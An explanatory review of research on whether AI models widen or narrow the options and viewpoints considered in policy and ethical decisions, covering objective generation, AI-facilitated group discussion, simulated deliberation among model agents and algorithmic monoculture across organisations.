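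Writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. When Röttger and colleagues warned a new group about these distortions, people didn't edit more or like the AI paragraphs less. The study measured how writers came across, not whether they considered fewer things or changed their minds. Even so, a council that invites written comments on an empty school could misread them if many residents use AI, for example by taking someone who only leans towards housing to be firmly committed to it.

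## Can AI help a decision-maker find options they would have missed?

AI can probably help one person or team find options they would have missed, because people working alone miss so many. Even a model that omits some values may list several others that its user has forgotten. But a longer list often repeats the same few ideas in different words, and people who let a model define the problem may give less attention to the larger choices.

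### How much people miss on their own

*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of personally important decisions. In the first study, people identified fewer than half of their alternatives when the full set wasn't obvious. The options they missed were as good, on average, as the ones they found, so people don't simply think of their best options first.

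People also overlook some of what they want from a decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them and marked which ones they had already written down. In all three studies, they had left out about half of the objectives they ticked.

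| Decision | Students | Objectives that mattered | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Many of the missed objectives were important. In the second study, 35% of students hadn't listed the objective they later ranked first. The internship students were making a real choice and had a week to think about it, but they still missed objectives that they later rated 6.8 out of 9, close to the 7.4 they gave the ones they had listed.

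Students left about half of the master list unticked, which suggests they weren't just ticking anything plausible and so exaggerating how much they had missed. Bond and colleagues also added an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. Students were also generous in matching their own objectives to the master list, which would make their lists look more complete than they were. It's harder to rule out that reading the list gave people some new wishes instead of reminding them of old ones. That would be a greater concern if the list came from a model biased towards certain values.

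In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney found that people miss objectives because they consider too few kinds and don't think deeply enough about each kind. A model could help with both problems, since it can quickly produce a list like the one the students saw. A planning team may miss less than a single student because it can draw on several people's memories, but Bond and colleagues report similar omissions in a case study of executives at the disc-drive maker Seagate.

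### Starting from values

Keeney's remedy is to think about values before options. According to Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, people usually work backwards, reacting to a problem by picking among the options in front of them. Keeney (2021) recommends defining the decision first, then identifying a complete set of objectives and only then creating alternatives. For an empty school, the method works roughly as follows:

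1. Define the decision. "What should we do with this site?" allows more answers than "Who should rent this building?"
2. List the objectives, each with a verb, an object and a direction, such as "minimise the cost of the empty building".
3. Separate ends from means by asking why each objective matters. If a lower cost matters only because it leaves more money for teaching, it is a means objective, and money for teaching is closer to a fundamental objective, something people want for its own sake in this decision.
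4. Take each objective in turn and think of options that would achieve it.
5. Compare the options using only the fundamental objectives.

The third step depends on whose values are at stake. Bond and colleagues give the example of knowledge, which some students want only for a higher salary and others want for its own sake. Similarly, open space might be a means to children's health for one resident and an end in itself for another, so nobody can sort the objectives correctly without knowing what the people concerned care about.

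There is good evidence for the fourth step. Siebert and Keeney's other four studies tested ways of using objectives as prompts and confirmed that these prompts increase both the number and the quality of the alternatives people create. The studies didn't involve AI, so people may be able to get some of the benefit of a model by using their objectives as prompts on their own.

### What is on a model's list of objectives?

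Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested whether a model could do the second step. They chose six published studies in which decision analysts had worked out objectives for an organisation or a policy, including the evacuation of large buildings, military energy use and self-driving cars. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for objectives for the same decisions. One prompt only asked for objectives, while the other also described nine properties of a good set and told the model to leave out means objectives. Simon and Siebert scored every list from 1 to 7 on each property, and original study authors reviewed the scores.

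Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. But as sets, the lists scored only 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. Nearly all the lists had 20 objectives, many of which were means to other ends. For self-driving cars, the model listed a short response time, which matters because it makes the cars safer, but left out speed and comfort. Its objectives for evacuating buildings didn't cover the risk to rescuers or the effect on friends and relatives.

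The detailed prompt barely helped, raising 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowering six. The military energy lists scored highest for completeness, perhaps because the analysts took their objectives from public documents that the model may have seen in training.

Keeney reviewed the two evacuation lists and called them "better than most individuals could create", but said that neither was fit for a good decision analysis because both mixed means with ends. Both lists had scored only 1.5 for completeness, but a list can be far less complete than an expert's and still include many things an ordinary person would forget. Simon and Siebert didn't ask ordinary people for lists, so Keeney's comparison is based on his experience, not on a measurement.

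A stronger model might also do better. Simon and Siebert found broadly similar results with larger models from 2025, but those models are now old too. In the moral dilemmas that Zhu and Lazar studied, leading models covered most of the experts' points when asked for a list.

### Why repetition matters

Redundant objectives can change a decision. Analysts often score each option *a* with an additive value function,

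$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(a)$$

where $v_i(a)$ is how well the option does on objective *i*, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. Suppose the objectives for an empty school are affordable homes and open space. Housing scores 8 out of 10 for homes and 1 for open space, while a park scores 0 and 10. With equal weights, the park wins by 5 to 4.5.

Now suppose a model adds the objective "maximise the number of family homes built", which matters only because it makes homes more affordable. Each option scores the same on it as on affordable homes. With three equal weights, housing wins by 5.7 to 3.3 because affordability is counted twice, even though the planner's values haven't changed.

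For two of the six decisions, Simon and Siebert tried to improve the lists by giving the model tips for thinking of objectives, then an expert's critique of its first attempt. Together, the tips and critique cut each list from 20 objectives to six.

| Score out of 7 | Cybersecurity: 20 objectives | Cybersecurity: 6 objectives | Drug development: 20 objectives | Drug development: 6 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
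| Complete | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Essential objectives only | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| No redundancy | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The short lists covered about as much as the long ones. But Bond and colleagues point out that means objectives help people think of alternatives, even though they are a poor basis for choosing between them. A planner might do well to use a model's full list when looking for options and a much shorter one when comparing them.

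Simon and Siebert propose a four-step procedure for combining human and AI lists of objectives. People brainstorm their own list and separately ask a model for one, so that they don't anchor on the model's objectives. They then merge the two lists, keeping only objectives that are essential and not redundant. Next, the model improves the wording of individual objectives, and a person, ideally a decision analyst, groups similar ones and removes overlaps. Finally, the decision-makers check that the whole set fits the decision.

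Their worked example on military energy combines a human list of nine objectives, invented for the example, with a model's list of 12. Merging reduced these to nine, and only six remained by the end. Two of the nine had come only from the model. A person merged one of them with a similar objective and deleted the other. "Minimize political friction", from the human list, was also lost in the merging, though an official who has to get the plan through a legislature might want it back. Each cut involves a judgement about what matters, so the person doing the merging is as influential as the model.

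### Letting the model define the problem

A model can also help with Keeney's first step, defining the decision. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised trial of this with 305 MBA students. *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024), evidently the registration of the same trial, describes the plan. Students would read a short case about a company with falling profits, explain the fall and list the company's options. One group would work without a model, another would use one only to list the options, and a third would use one for both tasks.

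Students who used an AI model listed more alternatives. But when they also used it to formulate the problem, their alternatives had less "strategic focus". This didn't happen when they used it only to produce and evaluate ideas.

Strategic focus is different from diversity. It probably refers to one of the registered outcomes, the number or share of options that two coders judged to be strategic "rather than operational" without knowing which group a student was in. For a school district, converting a building to housing would presumably be strategic, and hiring a cheaper security firm would be operational. Ten ways to run an empty building more cheaply could be very diverse but have no strategic focus.

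The share of strategic options can fall without people overlooking any. Someone who would list five options alone, three of them strategic, might list eight with a model, four of them strategic. The share would fall from 60% to 50% even though the list had gained a strategic option. A fall in the number of strategic options as well would be more worrying.

The INSEAD researchers suggest that people anchor on the model's account of the problem, which limits their later search. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested, but it is plausible for policy too. A planner can define the problem as the cost of an empty building or start from what the neighbourhood lacks, and that choice is a value judgement. Accepting the first definition will lead them to look for tenants and savings, while the second may lead them to think of a clinic.

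Using a model can also make people's thinking broader but shallower. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim asked 348 people to predict which of two startups would be more successful. Breadth was the number of categories a person considered, and depth was the detail within each. For example, mentioning a large foreign market as well as a large domestic one adds depth, and moving on to competition within the industry adds breadth. People who used a model considered more categories in less detail than people who didn't. They also felt more overloaded with information, and their predictions were no better.

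That result is discouraging for investors, but breadth in a value-laden decision has benefits besides better prediction. A planner who remembers disabled residents can consider their needs, even if the forecast of rental income is no more accurate.

### More ideas or different ideas?

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured the number and variety of ideas separately. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, asked 1,053 first-year students to recommend ways for a university shop to reach more alumni. Students had access to ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The training taught them to explain why an idea should work and what would show that it didn't.

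ChatGPT raised the number of ideas in each recommendation by more than half a standard deviation, but had a much smaller effect on how varied those ideas were. It had no clear effect on how much one student's main idea differed from other students', whereas most of the earlier experiments found one. Training in causal reasoning raised the variety of each student's ideas by about half a standard deviation and made different students' ideas less alike. These effects remained when trained students also had ChatGPT.

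The experiment assigned whole classes, only 13 in total, to the conditions, so differences between classes could explain some of the results. Raters also preferred the recommendations written with ChatGPT and gave lower scores to unusual ones, so a planner whose manager grades the same way has little reason to look for the more varied list.

Models find some options that people miss. In *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025) collected suggestions from a Reddit advice forum for 106 problems, about 14 per problem, and asked three small open models for their own suggestions. The models proposed many actions that no commenter had suggested, and the sample the researchers checked was useful overall. But the models also missed many of the commenters' suggestions. The study left out moral dilemmas, so it can't show whether the same holds where values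 conflict most.

Kostiuk and colleagues also separate actions that compete from those that can be combined. If an office worker has eaten a coworker's cookie by mistake, owning up and keeping quiet are competing options, but the worker could buy the coworker lunch either way. A list of 12 actions may therefore contain only two or three real alternatives.

### Proposals for social security in China

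Few studies directly compare policy options from people and models. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the policy recommendations from ten papers in a Chinese journal on social security. They then asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, to write new ones based on the rest of each paper. Three experts ranked the original recommendations and the two models' versions without knowing which was which. DeepSeek-R1's ranked first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o's ranked last for nine.

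Ke and colleagues compare the researchers' and DeepSeek's proposals in detail for a paper on insurance for delivery riders and couriers. They sort the proposals under ten headings, five of which appear in both sets. Four appear only in DeepSeek's, but two of these, a timetable and a feasibility assessment, concern carrying out the plan rather than further options. The other two, service points at delivery depots and rewards for people who keep up their contributions, did add options. One reward would give contributors priority for school places and public housing, which some people would oppose because it penalises children for their parents' missed payments. Only the researchers proposed changing the minimum contribution period for pensions and the rules for outpatient insurance.

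For a paper on disabled older people, GPT-4o suggested easier access to subsidies and more publicity for the duty to care for one's parents. The researchers treated the whole family as needing support, and proposed paid care leave and payments to relatives who provide care. GPT-4o had overlooked much of what carers need, and so missed a whole group of options.

These comparisons have limits. DeepSeek helped condense the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points, which may have made the researchers' proposals look less substantial, although other experts checked the bullet points. The models also started from papers in which people had already defined the problem and collected the evidence. Still, in the delivery case, combining the two sets of proposals would have given a policymaker more options than either set alone.

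### An empty school, with and without AI

In a hypothetical example, a planner is considering whether to sell an empty school, turn it into housing or open a nursery there. Following Keeney's method, she sets these options aside and lists four goals: more money for teaching, affordable family homes, open space for neighbours and enough school places if pupil numbers recover. Working from each goal without AI, she adds three more options: a lease to an arts company, a public park and temporary homes that could become classrooms again.

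She then asks a model for objectives and gets 12. Seven reword her own, four are means rather than ends, and one, care for disabled adults, is a new end. The table shows which of the 12 lead to new options.

| On the model's list | Type | New options |
|---|---|---|
| Seven versions of her own objectives | Repeats | None |
| Minimise the time the building stands empty | Means | Short lets to small businesses |
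| Maximise rental income | Means | Offices |
| Two other means, on security and repairs | Means | None |
| Improve care for disabled adults | End | Adult day centre |

The model helped her go from six options to nine. Short lets and offices are new ways to raise money for teaching, which she already wanted to do, while the day centre serves people she had not considered. In this example, the method alone added as many options as the model did, so comparing a planner with AI to one with no method would overstate the model's contribution. Neither list mentions the neighbours who walk their dogs on the school field, and the planner may not hear about them unless she visits or asks.

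### When is a longer list a wider one?

One useful test is whether a new option could be somebody's first choice. In terms of the value function, an option *b* widens a set *A* if there is some reasonable set of weights *w* for which

$$V_w(b) > \max_{a \in A} V_w(a)$$

In the earlier example, housing scored 8 for affordable homes and 1 for open space, while the park scored 0 and 10. Adding a second housing scheme that scores 7 and 1 lengthens the list without widening it, because nobody who cares only about these two objectives would put it first. Adding a site split between homes and open space, scoring 5 and 7, widens the list because it is the best option for anyone who gives affordable homes between about 38% and 67% of the weight.

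This test can be too strict, because a compromise that nobody ranks first may still be the option that most people can accept. The test also depends on having the right objectives. An adult day centre might score 0 for homes and 1 for open space, and so fail the test however those two are weighted. But suppose care for disabled adults is also an objective, and the day centre scores 10 on it while the other options score 0. The day centre then comes first for anyone who gives care more than about 35% of the weight and splits the rest equally between homes and open space. A planner who had never thought of disabled adults could see the day centre on a model's list and cross it off as irrelevant.

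## What happens to the range of views when policy or ethics is deliberated with AI?

Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before deciding, gives some protection against one person's blind spots. If a planner crosses an adult day centre off her list, for example, a colleague who cares for a disabled relative can put it back. How AI affects that protection depends on its role. A model that only runs the discussion can bring out facts that only one member knows. A model that drafts a shared statement can record minority objections, but people still tend to move towards the majority. When models replace the people, the discussion starts with much less disagreement.

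### What officials use AI for

The British government built Redbox, a chatbot that helped officials summarise documents and draft briefings. It had 5,330 users at its peak, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The government has since closed it, partly because officials can now use commercial tools such as Microsoft Copilot. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that work continues on Consult, which sorts the public's responses to government consultations.

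The trade department has kept its own tool developed from Redbox. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a feature that checks draft advice to ministers. One policy adviser praised how it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases". Because the official has already written a draft, the model has less influence on the first list of options, though it could still push different officials towards the same kind of argument.

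More than half of Singapore's 150,000 public officers regularly use the government's chatbot, Pair, according to HRD's *New AI tool suite for Singapore's public officers underway*. Officers use Pair Chat for writing, analysis and coding, and Open Government Products, the government team that builds the chatbot, has added searches of the web, parliamentary debates and court judgments. Officers are also testing a new platform for AI agents, and The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reported in June that it would be rolled out more widely later in the year.

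Singapore's Ideathon is closer to the brainstorming experiments. GovTech's *LaunchPad* describes it as a place where officers from across government can raise problems and brainstorm solutions together, using several models instead of one. Using several models may add little variety, because different companies' models tend to be similar. Officers from different agencies, such as housing and health, could add more because they know different things.

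The number of AI users doesn't show how often officials ask AI for policy options. Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 37 senior public servants in Australia for *The future of Generative AI in policy work*. They found that generating ideas was one of several uses, but early adoption had focused on internal administration and analysis. They warn that some complex problems need solutions that "cannot emerge from what has been done before".

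The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* similarly argues, in Britain's case, that models tend to give "standard" answers and rarely suggest radical ones unless the user pushes them. They are trained on written text, which contains little about a field's newest ideas or about how institutions work in practice. That text may cover health policy extensively, for example, but not which hospital targets staff are currently gaming.

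The paper also raises the concern that a model's draft can hide trade-offs. Suppose a council officer asks for a draft recommendation on an empty school, and the model recommends housing because it would bring in the most rent. The draft puts revenue ahead of open space without making that choice explicit. If the officer doesn't notice, councillors who would have put open space first may never realise there was a choice.

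These warnings are based on experience of government rather than an experiment. The Institute for Government also expects benefits, because officials who spend less time summarising documents could spend more time with front-line staff, learning things nobody has written down.

### Sorting the public's responses

Consult, an AI tool for sorting consultation responses, can affect the range of views before officials start deliberating. It produces a list of themes from all the responses to a consultation question. Officials edit and approve the list, then a language model assigns themes to each response. For a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts spent another 22 hours checking them. According to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team is testing Consult on a few live consultations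 and plans a wider roll-out in 2027.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the AI tool Consult on a consultation about disability benefits. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of 70,738 responses. In a separate sample of 17,000 responses, two reviewers chose identical themes for 65%. The team concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

However, the reviewers started from Consult's themes and edited them, which makes the comparison too favourable to Consult. If two reviewers each independently left 73% of its answers unchanged, both would leave the same answer unchanged only about 53% of the time. They would therefore agree with each other less than with Consult, even if its themes were no better than theirs. Reviewers may also have anchored on the themes they were shown.

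The responses that fit no theme are more important for the search for options. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses, about 3,200, as raising something that wasn't on the list of themes. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes this as a sign that the list missed no common theme. It also checked whether errors changed the order of the most frequent themes, but this check excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses.

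That is a sensible way to measure what most people are worried about, but it can easily miss a use for a school that only one resident has thought of. People who sort responses by hand also miss rare ideas, so Consult may be no worse. Officials can still read the original responses, and the water review's team read those from stakeholders in full.

AI may miss some people's views more often than others'. Consult performed equally well for people with and without a disability. But according to Computer Weekly, the team behind a similar tool at the transport department warned that a model may do worse on responses that use slang or poor English.

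### A model that runs the discussion

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could facilitate group discussions, managing them without contributing to their substance. The 138 groups, each made up of three strangers, met in a text chat to choose the best of three candidates for a university job.

Each member saw six facts about every candidate, four shared with the whole group and two known only to that member. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own facts pointed to a different person. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task, because the group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know separately.

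In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat. After each new message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus, and it stepped in if any score exceeded 70 out of 100. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't supply the answer. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others.

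Whether the model wrote to everyone or to members privately, all three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without AI. Groups revealed an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate when the model wrote to everyone, compared with 1.7 without AI. The average was 1.9 when the model wrote to members privately, which wasn't clearly different from having no AI.

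*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment with a less encouraging result, asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got people to share more information, but neither it nor human facilitators significantly improved the groups' decisions.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. In the city task, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city, so groups had little disagreement to make them look further. In the hiring task, members started out leaning towards different candidates. The facilitators also differed. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, while GPT-5 posted when it judged that a message would help.

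Both tasks had a right answer, which a value-laden decision doesn't. One more fact can settle who has the most exceptional ratings, but not whether open space is worth more than homes. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over. Still, people deciding what to do with a school also know different things, so a facilitator that draws out a quiet resident who walks her dog on the field could add a consideration nobody else would have raised. Córdova and colleagues also cite work by Rayan in which AI prompts increased the variety of topics covered in group brainstorming.

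The push towards agreement is more worrying. Groups with AI sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate and were more likely to vote unanimously. That was useful in the experiment, where members earned a bonus only if they all chose the right person. In a meeting about a school, quick agreement could cut off a minority before it had made its case. The model's arguments against an early consensus should counter this, but the experiment didn't test its three kinds of message separately.

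### A model that drafts a shared statement

A mediator goes further than a facilitator by proposing something the group might agree on. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied the conditions for fair public debate.

Participants first write their opinions on a question. The model drafts a group statement from these opinions, using predictions of which wording people with different views would rank highly. Participants then rate and criticise the draft, and the model revises it in light of their criticism.

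*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) summarises a study of 5,734 people in Britain that covered divisive issues such as immigration and universal childcare. Participants preferred an AI model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, fairer and more informative. Participants' views also converged more than they did in discussions without a mediator.

The revised statements mentioned the minority's criticisms, but disagreement among the participants shrank as support for majority positions tended to grow more than support for minority ones.

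Suppose three residents want housing on a school site and two want to keep all of it as open space. The first draft of a group statement recommends housing. After the two object, the second draft recommends housing on most of the site and a small park on the rest. All five might prefer the second draft to the first, and the park may be a new option that none of them had suggested. But the statement no longer includes the option of keeping the whole site open, and if the council receives only that statement, it won't know that two of the five residents originally preferred that option.

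Flechtner criticises the evidence for the Habermas Machine on other grounds, arguing that high ratings show that people liked the statements but not that they worked through one another's reasons. The model may just have found wording that everyone could accept. "The site should serve the whole community" would probably get high ratings from all five residents without bringing them closer to a decision.

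He claims only that the original result fits both explanations, not that it is wrong. One finding that supports the machine is that people's own positions moved as well as their ratings of the text, since vague wording could have raised the ratings without changing positions. A council may also want an acceptable statement more than it wants residents to understand one another. But the change in positions doesn't prove that people reasoned together, because the experiments with biased writing assistants show that people can drift towards a text without noticing.

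AI can also change who joins a discussion. Sharoff cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. The effect was strongest among people already sceptical of AI. If those people don't take part, the group starts with a narrower range of views.

But AI could also bring in people whom official language keeps out. A European project called iDem adapts texts for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities, for example by rewriting a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" to say how long babies born in Scotland could expect to live. Its researchers found that 92% to 96% of the sentences they checked in European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. A resident who can't follow a consultation paper is unlikely to contribute an idea to it, so simpler language may widen the range of views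 even if the model suggests no ideas.

### Models in place of participants

Some researchers have proposed using models to speak for people who are absent from a discussion, or to simulate whole assemblies. Flechtner tested how well models deliberate by running 1,320 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to consider a policy question. He used 11 configurations of models from late 2025. Nine used a single model for all five agents, and two mixed models from different developers.

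Before and after each discussion, the agents rated a list of considerations and ranked a list of policies. In 660 of the 1,980 runs, they answered the same questions twice without a discussion, to measure how much their answers changed without one. Flechtner compared the agents' answers with those of 407 people who had taken part in the real assemblies.

He didn't treat agreement as the aim. Political scientists use the term meta-consensus for a shared understanding of how considerations relate to choices, which people can have while still disagreeing about what to do. The Deliberative Reason Index measures it as

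$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\bigr|$$

Here $C_i$ is person *i*'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ is their ranking of the policies, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs of people. The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if two people put everything in the same order and −1 if their orders are opposite.

Two residents form only one pair, so the index is 1 minus twice the gap between the two correlations. If the residents rank four uses for a school the same way except that their top two are swapped, their rankings have a correlation of 0.8. If their ratings of the considerations also have a correlation of 0.8, the gap is zero and the index is 1. The table shows two other cases.

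| Two residents | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on uses | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons, similar choices | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Opposed reasons, opposed choices | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Mostly different reasons, similar choices | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Two people who disagree about almost everything can therefore score as high as two who agree, as long as their choices differ about as much as their reasons do. The third case scores low because the residents want similar things for different reasons, so their agreement might not last. Flechtner measured diversity separately, as the average distance between people's questionnaire answers, because the index doesn't measure it.

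On surface qualities such as respect and justification, the AI discussions scored 2.94 on a 0–4 scale, close to the 2.98 for a large deliberation among Europeans. But when agents were prompted to follow the norms of good deliberation, the index rose by only about 0.03, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with a rise of about 0.10 in the human assemblies.

The models' largest gain, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on more ethically contested topics, including Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. With only 12 topics, differences between individual topics are uncertain. If the pattern holds, discussion among models helps least with value-laden questions, where deliberation is most important.

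### Less disagreement from the start

The gap in diversity was much larger. People's answers started an average of 18.8 apart, while the models' started about 6.5 apart. Mixing models from different developers raised the models' starting figure to about 9.5, still only half the human level.

During deliberation, the average distance between people's answers fell by 1.2, or about 6%, as the participants came to understand one another better, while the distance between the models' answers rose by 0.3 to 0.4. Flechtner reports that the models rarely challenged one another and mostly differed by developing separate parts of a position they already shared, so the increase doesn't mean that they found new disagreements. After converging, people's answers were still about two and a half times as far apart as the models'.

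The study's design probably exaggerates the starting gap. Flechtner set the models' temperature to zero, so that each agent would give its most likely answer, and gave agents in the same group the same instructions. Five copies of one model will naturally give similar answers that way. The mixed groups are a fairer test, and they still disagreed much less than people did, though their temperature was also zero.

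Flechtner also tried giving the agents different views. For each topic, he sorted assembly members into five clusters by how they rated the considerations, and had a model describe each cluster's values in a few sentences. He then gave each of the five agents one description and told it to hold that view. He ran 60 of these discussions on three topics, using two models.

The descriptions raised starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human level. Part of the excess comes from the method, because each description emphasised the five considerations on which a cluster differed most from the average, and every cluster got one agent regardless of size. On energy policy, one agent represented a single person and another represented 14. A group like this can show which positions people hold, but not how common they are.

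More diversity at the start did not clearly improve deliberation, as measured by the index. In the human assemblies on these topics, average agreement between pairs of people rose by 0.077 on considerations and 0.104 on policies. Among the AI agents, it rose by 0.066 on considerations but barely changed on policies. Flechtner suggests that people change their preferences to fit the reasons they have come to share, whereas the agents' reasons change to fit their existing preferences.

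That explanation is tentative, because the trial was small and changes in a model's answers don't show how it reached them. But if it is right, a council that simulated a residents' meeting could see the agents come to agree on what matters without learning whether real residents would change their minds about the school.

Simulated residents can also misrepresent individual positions, as the Chilean voting study showed. Flechtner cites Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who used the same index to test how well 54 models matched 526 people after deliberation. People scored higher in 19 of 24 cases, although more than half of the models did about as well as people on average.

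Flechtner concludes that models can summarise information, translate, or suggest considerations that a participant may have missed, as long as people do the weighing. His experiments support the warning about simulated participants better than they support these uses, because no people took part in the discussions. Discussions among five AI agents can't show whether one AI participant would add a view to a human group or crowd one out.

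### Groups of models and moral dilemmas

Discussion can also change a model's moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. Each agent rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to cause harm for a greater benefit.

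In groups, all six models rated harm as more acceptable in dilemmas that involved hurting someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. On average, being in a group raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80%. The change was largest for Google's Gemma 3, while for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 it was clear only in groups of three. The models' ratings didn't clearly change when the harm was less direct, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several.

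Groups of people also become more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit. One study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite found that people in groups pay more attention to consequences. The models changed for other reasons. Some gave less weight to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to the decision-maker. A group of models can therefore reach the same verdict as a group of people while prioritizing different considerations.

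This is a change in the average judgment, so it is evidence of steering more than of narrowing. It still matters for anyone who asks several copies of a model to debate a case and treats their agreement as independent opinions, because the copies start with the same leanings and the discussion can push them further in one direction.

A hospital ethics committee could make that mistake, but these experiments involved no committees, so they can't show how its members would respond to a model's advice. Testing a committee the way Flechtner tested his agents would require a validated questionnaire, and he lists ethics consultations among the areas that don't yet have one.

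## What follows when many organisations consult the same models?

If fifty councils ask the same model for ideas and all decide to turn their empty schools into housing, their agreement may reflect little more than one opinion. Sharing a source of advice like this is called algorithmic monoculture, and it can help each organisation while leaving the whole group worse off. Most of the theory concerns hiring, where several things limit the damage, but some of those limits disappear when organisations share a source of options instead of a ranking of job applicants.

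### Better advice, worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two employers can both be worse off when they switch to an algorithm that is more accurate than their own judgement. In their model, both employers rank the same candidates, each using either its own judgement or an algorithm that gives both the same ranking. They then hire one person each, in random order, taking their highest-ranked candidate still available.

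Suppose two councils are each hiring a planner from three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either council. Rankings by a council's own judgement and by the algorithm both contain errors. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a council's own judgement and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a council's own judgement. The table shows the average value of the planner a council hires.

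| This council uses | Other council uses its own judgement | Other council uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each council does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, but they average 61.8 when both use it and 62.1 when neither does. When they share a ranking, the council that hires second takes the next name on the same list, so one mistake can make both hires worse, whereas with separate judgements it would assess the remaining candidates independently.

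Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model this can happen whatever the candidates are worth and however good the employers' own judgement is. The loss may be small. It is about 4% in one of their examples, and in another, with three employers, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss can be much larger if a bad hire does more harm than good. Sharing a ranking isn't always harmful. Under a different model of ranking errors it makes no difference, and under a third, with 15 candidates, an employer can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

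Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the loss. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They allow any number of employers, each choosing among several shared and private sources of advice. Once no employer can gain by switching source,

$$\frac{W_{\text{best}}}{W_{\text{actual}}} \le 2$$

where $W$ is the total value of everyone hired. In the table, the ratio is only about 1.01. The best total there, 125.3, comes from one council using the algorithm and the other not.

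The proof compares the people hired under the best arrangement with those actually hired. If other employers have already taken at least half of the best arrangement's value by the time each employer's turn comes, the actual hires include that half. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and employers could get at least that much by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. None of them wants to switch, so they must already be doing at least as well.

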